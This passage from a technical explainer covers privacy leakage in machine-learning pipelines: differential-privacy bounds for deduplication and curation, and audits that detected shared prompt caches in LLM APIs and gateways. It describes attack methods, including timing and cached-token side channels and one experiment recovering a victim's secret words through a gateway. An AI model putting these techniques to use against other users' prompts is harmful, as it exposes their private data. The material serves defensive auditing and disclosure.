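Suppose the hospital removes near-duplicate letters and then publishes a noisy count of those that mention asthma, with an ε of 0.1. If no group of near-copies can have more than five letters, adding or removing one letter affects at most five others, and the whole procedure has an ε of at most 0.6. If neighbouring datasets are instead defined by replacing a letter, the change affects at most ten others and the limit is 1.1.

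Group privacy for six letters would also give 0.6, because a deletion always counts as a full change. The theorem is more useful when preprocessing changes many records slightly. If the hospital has 10,000 records and fills 100 missing values with the average of the others, ε rises by only about 2%, whereas group privacy would multiply it by 101.

The theorem doesn't yet settle the case that Debenedetti and colleagues attacked. Hu and colleagues give no bound for deduplication followed by DP-SGD with random batches. They give one bound for a version of DP-SGD that uses every record in every step, and another for a version that requires a convex loss, which excludes neural networks.

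### Refusing a dangerous dataset

Hub-and-spoke data are the worst case for Hu and colleagues' bound. With 256 spokes, the factor 1 + p is 257, and the bound is no better than group privacy.

To refuse such data privately, they use a method called propose-test-release:

1. The developer proposes a limit, such as a maximum size for any group of near-copies.
2. The system calculates how many records would have to change before the dataset exceeded the limit, and adds random noise to that number.
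3. If the noisy number is above ln(2/δ)/ε, the system processes the data and trains the model. Otherwise it refuses.

With an ε of 1 and a δ of one in 100,000, the margin in the third step is about 12 records. Suppose an attacker has planted 256 spokes around a photograph of Lindqvist. The dataset exceeds the limit if the photograph is present and is one record away from exceeding it if the photograph is absent. In both cases the dataset falls far short of the required margin, so the system almost always refuses, and the attacker learns almost nothing about Lindqvist from the refusal.

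For principal component analysis (PCA), which compresses records into fewer numbers, the test adds one more ε to the total. Hu and colleagues don't work out the case of deduplication. If the test were used there, an attacker could stop the hospital from training at all by planting spokes. The test would also have to search for places where a record that isn't in the data would link many others, since looking for existing groups would miss the spokes.

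The limit would also have to be well above the size of the largest group, because anyone can enlarge a group by adding near-copies one at a time. If the largest group has five letters and the margin is 12, the limit must be at least 17. The privacy calculation then has to allow for groups of 17, which raises the factor from 6 to 18.

Their one accuracy experiment used 1,000 artificial records of 6,000 numbers each. They trained private classifiers with the same total ε after ordinary PCA, after differentially private PCA, and with no preprocessing. Ordinary PCA, with its privacy loss counted in the total ε, gave the lowest error, followed by no preprocessing and then private PCA. So accounting for the leakage from a non-private step can give better accuracy than making the step private, but the experiment doesn't show whether this holds for deduplication.

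### Adding noise to data curation

*Curation Leaks* takes the other approach and adds noise to the step that uses private pictures to choose public ones. It tests three versions:

- **Nearest neighbour:** For each public picture, the system adds noise to its similarity to every private picture and takes the highest result.
- **Average embedding:** The system averages the private pictures' embeddings, adds noise once, and compares every public picture with the result.
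- **TRAK:** The system clips the private pictures' gradients, averages them, and adds noise once, much like a single step of DP-SGD.

The table gives the attack's TPR at an FPR of 1% on scores guided by 1,000 private CIFAR-10 pictures. Random guessing would give 1%.

| Stated ε | Nearest neighbour | Average embedding | TRAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 98.4% | 1.6% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 85.9% | 1.6% | 100% |
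| 100 | 5.4% | 1.6% | 33.2% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| 5 | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.4% |

In measurements at an ε of 10, the attack performs close to random guessing, but the guarantee doesn't ensure this. It allows probabilities to change by a factor of about 22,000, which would permit an attack that finds nearly every member at this false-positive rate.

The measurement may also overstate how well the noise protects. The researchers fitted their attack to scores computed without noise, and an attacker who knew about the noise could adapt. With the nearest-neighbour version, the attacker could also combine the scores of many public pictures to average out some of the noise.

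The stated ε for that version has a related problem. The researchers choose the noise for one public picture's score, but the scores of all 12.8 million pictures in the pool depend on the same private set. *Curation Leaks* gives no total ε for the pool, and it would be far above 10 if the developer published every score. The other two versions avoid this because they add noise to a single average, and computing more scores from that noisy average does not increase ε.

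*Curation Leaks* leaves the trade-off between privacy and accuracy to future work, so it doesn't show whether the selected pictures would still be worth training on. The noise levels suggest that the answer differs between versions. At an ε of 10, the nearest-neighbour version adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.97 to similarities that can't exceed 1, which could make the selection close to random. The average-embedding version adds only about 0.001 to each entry, so its selection should stay closer to the one it would make without noise. But an average may be a poor guide if the private pictures vary widely.

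### Adding up a whole pipeline

If every step has its own guarantee, the developer can combine the guarantees into one for the whole pipeline. Simply adding them overstates the total. For two Gaussian steps with distances μ₁ and μ₂, the combined distance is √(μ₁² + μ₂²). Two Gaussian steps that each have an ε of 1 at a δ of one in 100,000 therefore have a total ε of about 1.5 at the same δ.

Real pipelines mix different kinds of noise, and researchers analyse each kind with a different version of differential privacy. Converting these analyses to a common form loses precision, so developers add more noise than they need. *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026) presents more precise ways to combine the analyses for systems that generate synthetic data, which may combine preprocessing, generation and DP-SGD. Its methods achieve the same privacy with less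 noise. One of them, a new version of the leading private synthetic data generator AIM, consistently produced more useful data than the original.

This kind of accounting needs a guarantee for each step, and an ordinary deduplication tool provides none. Private deduplication for federated learning doesn't provide one either. According to *Deduplication-while-Training*, existing schemes mainly use cryptography or trusted hardware to hide the records' contents during the comparison, which doesn't limit how much one client's record can affect the treatment of other records.

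## How is such leakage detected and measured?

A privacy proof covers only the steps its author included, so developers also need to test the whole system. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to generating private synthetic data, recommends attacking the finished product because this can expose implementation flaws anywhere in a complex pipeline.

### A test for the whole system

Suppose the hospital wants to check its writing assistant before release. It could proceed as follows:

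1. List every component that reads patients' letters or lets one user's queries affect another's. Include software that other companies run, such as gateways and tracking scripts.
2. List everything an outsider can observe. This includes the text of the answers, error codes, stop reasons, the delay before the first token, the gaps between later tokens, token counts, bills and rate limits. It also includes what happens to the outsider's later requests.
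3. Prepare two versions of the situation that differ in one respect. To test a data filter, add or remove one letter in the raw archive, before any cleaning. To test a monitor or cache, change one earlier query from another user.
4. Flip a coin to choose a version, run the whole system, send the attacker's queries and record every observation. Repeat this many times.
5. Test whether the observations differ between the versions, and measure how often an attacker could guess the coin flip from them.
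6. If they differ, switch off one component at a time until the difference disappears.

The two versions of the test must match in everything else. If another user sends a long prompt in one version and nothing in the other, the server is busier in the first, and the tester might mistake the extra load for a leak. Sun and Xiao avoid this by replacing the shared text with an equally long text that nobody else has sent. Components can also hide each other's leaks. For example, a slow output filter might hide the time saved by a cache, so the tester should repeat the test after removing or repairing any component.

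Tests of the standalone model miss most of these leaks. They leave out the monitors and caches through which one user's query can affect another's answer. They also miss leaks from data filters, because the tester adds or removes a record only after the filter has run. A developer who had run only LiRA on the classifiers that Debenedetti and colleagues attacked would have missed nearly all of the leak from deduplication.

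### An audit of 17 commercial services

Outsiders can run part of this test on services whose internals they can't inspect. In September and October 2024, Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 providers for shared prompt caches, playing both victim and attacker (*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, 2025).

Each prompt consisted of 5,000 random letters separated by spaces, which made every letter a separate token. The chance that two such prompts share even their first 15 letters is below one in 10²⁵, so no stranger's prompt could cause a match. The researchers measured two kinds of response time:

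- **Cache miss:** They sent a new random prompt.
- **Likely cache hit:** The victim's account sent a random prompt, and the attacker's account then sent one with the same first 4,750 letters and a different ending.

The researchers limited each answer to one token, so the response time was the time to the first token. If one request from the victim wasn't enough to reveal caching, they tried 5 and then 25, because a provider may spread requests over several servers with separate caches. They collected 250 response times of each kind in random order so that gradual changes in server load wouldn't favour either kind.

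If the two accounts don't share a cache, both procedures produce only misses, and their response times follow the same distribution. The researchers checked this with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every possible time t, the test takes the share of likely hits that arrived within t and subtracts the share of misses that did. The largest difference is

D = max over t of [F_hit(t) − F_miss(t)].

If 60% of likely hits but 20% of misses arrive within 0.3 seconds, D is at least 0.4. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a D at least this large if the accounts share no cache. The researchers required a p-value below 10⁻⁸. With 250 response times of each kind, D must be at least about 0.27 to meet that threshold. D is also the advantage (the TPR minus the FPR) that an attacker using the best cut-off time would have had on those measurements.

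In the first round, the researchers tested whether a user got a faster response when repeating their own prompt. If so, they tested prompts that shared only a beginning, first from the same user, then from two users in one organisation, and finally from users in different organisations.

| Widest sharing detected | Services |
|---|---|
| All users | Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, Perplexity, Replicate, and the embedding models of OpenAI and Azure |
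| One organisation | Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini |
| No caching detected at the provider | Amazon, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Groq, Hyperbolic, Mistral, OctoAI, Together |

The results for Anthropic and GPT-4o mini matched the companies' documentation, which suggests that the method identifies the level of sharing correctly. On the services where the researchers detected caching, an attacker who flagged only the fastest replies as cache hits would nearly always have been right but would have missed many hits. Detection worked well for prompts of about 1,000 tokens or more and was no better than chance for very short ones. Even the largest test of a chat model cost less than $9.

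Gu and colleagues notified the affected providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed the sharing in its embedding model.

Finding no timing difference doesn't prove that a service has no cache. DeepSeek's response times showed no significant difference, but its service also reported how many tokens came from the cache, and these counts confirmed that the researchers had produced hits. DeepSeek kept users' caches separate, so this wasn't a leak between users. Song and colleagues did detect DeepSeek's cache hits by timing, but with documents of at least 12,000 tokens.

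### What timing revealed about an embedding model

The audit also revealed an unpublished detail of the design of OpenAI's embedding model text-embedding-3-small. Most language models are decoders, in which each token's keys and values do not depend on later tokens. Some embedding models are encoders, in which they depend on the whole text. Changing the end of a text therefore changes the computation for every token in an encoder, but not for the earlier tokens in a decoder.

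OpenAI's embedding model answered faster when only the beginning of a prompt matched an earlier one. The embedding still changed with the ending, so the service wasn't returning a stored result. Gu and colleagues concluded that the model is a decoder, assuming it uses the transformer design common to such models. A separate cache for each user doesn't prevent this inference, because the attacker needs only their own prompts.

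When the researchers sent exactly the same text several times, the embeddings in the faster replies differed from those in the slower ones by about 0.0001 or less in each number. They suspect the cache stores embeddings at lower precision. A provider that delayed replies to hide cache hits could therefore still reveal them through the embeddings.

### Repeat audits

In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) applied the same approach to OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in November and December 2025. Fahey found no sharing between accounts that used the providers directly, but found it at all three when requests went through the gateway OpenRouter. OpenRouter sent its customers' requests under its own credentials, so each provider treated them as coming from a single customer. The sharing disappeared when customers supplied their own provider keys.

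No single signal would have revealed all three cases. On Groq, the reported token counts showed hits in every test between accounts, but the p-value for the difference in response times missed the 10⁻⁸ threshold. Fireworks reported no counts for these tests, but timing gave a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵. On OpenAI, only 4.8% of the requests showed a hit, far below the 50% Fahey required for detection by counts. But the prompts were random, so even a few hits are hard to explain without some sharing. OpenRouter acknowledged Fahey's report and asked for access to the code, but didn't respond to the invitation.

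Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, looked for the part of a gateway that causes the sharing. They relied on reported token counts instead of timing, and used four requests per test:

| Request | Cached tokens if shared | Cached tokens if separate |
|---|---|---|
| First user sends a new text | 0 | 0 |
| Second user sends the same text | Many | 0 |
| First user repeats the text | Many | Many |
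| Second user sends an unrelated text | 0 | 0 |

If the first user's repeat shows no cached tokens, the cache wasn't working during the test, so the result is inconclusive rather than negative. The unrelated text is a control for services that report cached tokens for everything.

The researchers set up five open-source gateways with one provider account for all customers, as the gateways' default settings allow. All five shared caches between customers, whether the provider was OpenAI or Anthropic. On OpenRouter, the researchers considered 28 popular models. They found sharing for 12 and separation for one, while 11 tests were inconclusive and four models went untested. The 15 models with inconclusive or no tests may also share caches, so they should not be counted as safe.

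They then changed one thing at a time. At one provider, requests crossed between users in five of five tests when the users shared a provider account and a namespace, a label that affects which cache a request reaches. Changing either the account or the namespace reduced this to zero of five. Fahey's comparison with customers' own keys couldn't isolate the cause because using those keys also changes routing and available capacity.

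Testing each gateway separately can also miss leakage. In a chain of two gateways, sharing between customers returned when the inner gateway overwrote the customer identity that the outer one had passed on.

### How many trials a claim needs

If an attack's false-positive rate is p, the chance of seeing no false positives in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence bound of roughly 3/n.

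| Non-member trials, no false positives | Upper limit on FPR |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A single false positive in n trials raises the upper limit on the true false-positive rate to about 4.7/n. When Sun and Xiao tested their attack on cached prompts, it made one false accusation in 782 trials, so the true rate could be as high as 0.61%. They calculate that, at that rate, a positive result is right at least 62% of the time if one candidate text in 100 is cached, but that minimum falls to 14% if one in 1,000 is.

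The TPR needs far fewer trials. With 100 members, a tester can estimate a TPR near 50% to within about 10 percentage points. A small experiment can also be enough to identify a cause. The five-against-zero result in *KeyPooling* has a p-value of 0.008, the lowest possible with two groups of five. That is good evidence that the namespace matters, but zero hits in five trials is still consistent with a true rate of up to 45%.

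These calculations assume independent trials. Testing 10,000 records on one trained model isn't the same as testing one record on 10,000 models. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) give an invented example in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. Half of all models happen to predict the target record perfectly without having trained on it, while every other record left out of training always has a high loss. The false-positive rate measured on the other records is zero, but the rate for the target is 50%.

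The tester should also choose cut-offs on different data from those used to score the attack. Sun and Xiao kept every setting fixed when they repeated their main experiment. Testing 20 observations at a 5% threshold produces one false alarm on average even if nothing leaks, so the threshold has to be stricter when testing many observations. Results also depend on the test conditions. When Sun and Xiao put an encrypted proxy in front of the server, as a real service might have, their false-positive rate rose from 0.13% to between 2.5% and 2.9%.

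### How small signals add up

A tiny p-value shows that a leak exists but doesn't measure its size, because with enough measurements even a minute difference becomes significant. An attacker can also benefit from repetition. If a single query lets the attacker guess a yes-or-no secret correctly 55% of the time, a majority vote over 101 queries is right about 84% of the time, and one over 1,001 queries about 99.9% of the time. A test that allows only one query would make this leak look minor, so the tester should allow as many queries as a real attacker could send from several accounts.

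Repeating a query helps only if the errors are independent and the queries don't change what they measure. Errors from network delays are often independent, but querying a cache changes it, because the attacker's first guess is stored there. Gu and colleagues could not extract prompts token by token, partly for this reason and partly because they couldn't reliably detect one additional cached token.

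Sun and colleagues accounted for the attacker's own entries by sending the same guesses after a second, similar text that the victim had never used, and subtracting those token counts from the ones for the victim's text. On one commercial gateway, this recovered eight secret words in a row, each from four known options. Repeating the attack without the victim produced no signal, which confirmed that the signal had come from the victim's text. The experiment took 258 requests, including these controls. The researchers found no commercial service on which they could reliably extract arbitrary text.

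### Four ways to measure a leak

A shadow pipeline extends shadow models to the components around the model. The tester runs the whole process many times, with and without a given record, and attacks each result. The table compares this with the other main methods.

| Method | Access needed | Cost | What a positive result can prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow pipeline | Similar data and a copy of every component | Often dozens or hundreds of training runs | How reliably an attacker can detect a record |
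| Planted canaries | A way to insert records or prompts | As little as one training run, or a set of prompts | That a particular canary reached the system or leaked from it |
| Timing and token counts | Two ordinary accounts | A few dollars per test | That one account's queries affect what another observes |
| DP audit | Usually control over the training data | One to thousands of training runs | That the true ε is at least a certain value |

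Outsiders usually can't build a shadow pipeline for a commercial service. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) notes that an outside auditor usually can query one deployed model but can't train others for comparison. Zhang and colleagues argue that without such comparisons, nobody can bound the false-positive rate of an ordinary membership inference attack, because nobody knows how the model would have behaved had it not been trained on the record.

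Randomly chosen canaries solve this problem. Suppose the hospital adds an invented letter containing a code drawn at random from 10,000 possibilities. After training, the tester measures the system's response to every possible code and ranks them. If the letter had no influence, the real code is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming first. If the tester declares a leak whenever the real code is among the top k of N, the false positive rate is at most k/N. The test needs no second model and works on memorization filters as well as models. The keys that Dragos planted in prompts use the same principle, because nobody could have guessed them.

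DP audits, which turn an attack's error rates into a lower bound on ε, also use canaries. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) describes the general procedure, in which the auditor flips a coin to decide whether to include a canary, runs the algorithm, tries to guess the coin flip from the output, and repeats this many times.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) says an audit should be efficient, end-to-end and tight, and notes that early audits ran an algorithm millions of times. According to *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025), classic audits still need hundreds or thousands of runs. Newer methods use many canaries in a single run, including or excluding each by a separate coin flip, but the resulting bound can be well below the true ε. *Let's Ask Gauss* attributes some of this gap to methods that reduce each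 canary's score to a yes-or-no guess, which discards information.

Even one run can be inconvenient for a large company, because planting canaries means changing a production dataset. *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* (Kalemaj, Melis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an audit that uses the data's natural randomness and leaves the dataset unchanged. Its experiments measure what a model reveals about records' labels, so they don't show whether the method could detect a model revealing whether a record was in the dataset.

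Ordinary canaries would probably miss the leak from deduplication. They are usually unrelated to each other, so a deduplication tool wouldn't remove them. To test for this leak in one run, the tester could plant several hundred separate groups of hub-and-spoke pictures and flip a coin for each group to decide whether to include the hub.

### Why a failed attack doesn't show safety

An attack can fail because the system is safe or because the attack is weak. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) retested five defences that had looked effective in earlier tests. They adapted their attacks to each defence and focused on the most vulnerable records, which revealed about ten times as much leakage as the earlier tests had.

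They also describe a deliberately absurd defence that publishes whether one particular person's record is in the data and reveals nothing else. Across 50,000 records, the TPR of any attack can exceed its FPR by at most 0.002 percentage points, so the defence would look excellent in a standard evaluation even though it gives that person no privacy.

Similarly, ChatGPT had a filter that stopped it at a handful of names. A tester who tried 10,000 random names without a block could conclude only that the filter blocks fewer than about 0.03% of names, which could still be up to about 3,000 names out of 10 million.

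Canaries can also give false reassurance. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) tested a defence on CIFAR-10 with 500 deliberately mislabelled pictures as canaries. The defence filtered out about 75% of them, which substantially lowered the measured ε. This is good evidence that the defence protects records resembling the canaries, but a patient's unusual letter may be correctly labelled and so pass through the filter. The defence is also a data filter, so a tester should check whether its decisions leak information.

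A test may also miss a leak because it measures the wrong signal. Sun and Xiao reviewed published defences for shared caches and found that none had been tested to see whether the time saved by a cache hit affects later requests. A negative result is therefore most useful when testers report what the attacker could observe, how many queries the attacker could send and the largest advantage still consistent with the data.

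### Tools that search automatically

Two recent tools automate parts of this work. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents one of them, GRIEF, which tests model servers. GRIEF generates sequences of requests with exact timings, then changes their order, overlap and cancellations and looks for crashes, extreme delays or corrupted answers. Because a language model's answers can vary slightly between runs, GRIEF replays each suspicious sequence under controlled conditions. If an answer changed only because two tokens were almost equally likely, it classifies the difference as harmless.

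The researchers ran GRIEF on vLLM and SGLang for eight hours each and found 15 potential vulnerabilities, 10 of which developers have confirmed. Seven of the confirmed vulnerabilities involved corrupted state or failed isolation between requests. In one example, a user's answer contained a value from another user's request because the server had reused the wrong keys and values.

GRIEF looks for malfunctions, but a shared cache leaks when it works as intended. A similar tool could search for side channels by keeping the attacker's requests fixed, changing only another user's requests, and reporting any difference in what the attacker observes.

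*Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents SCAgent, which searches for side channels on iPhones rather than in machine-learning systems. A language model reads the operating system's documentation and suggests measurements that might reveal what a user is doing. Because the model can invent measurements, a verifier checks each suggestion against the documentation, confirms that an ordinary app could take the measurement, and tests whether the result differs between activities.

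SCAgent found 39 measurements that earlier research had not reported. By combining many weak signals, it identified which of 100 apps was open with 98.1% accuracy. Without any of the previously known channels, accuracy was still 95.0%, so blocking only those channels would have achieved little. Applying this approach to a deployed model would require a new set of possible observations, such as stop reasons and token counts. No published tool appears to do this for a whole machine-learning system.
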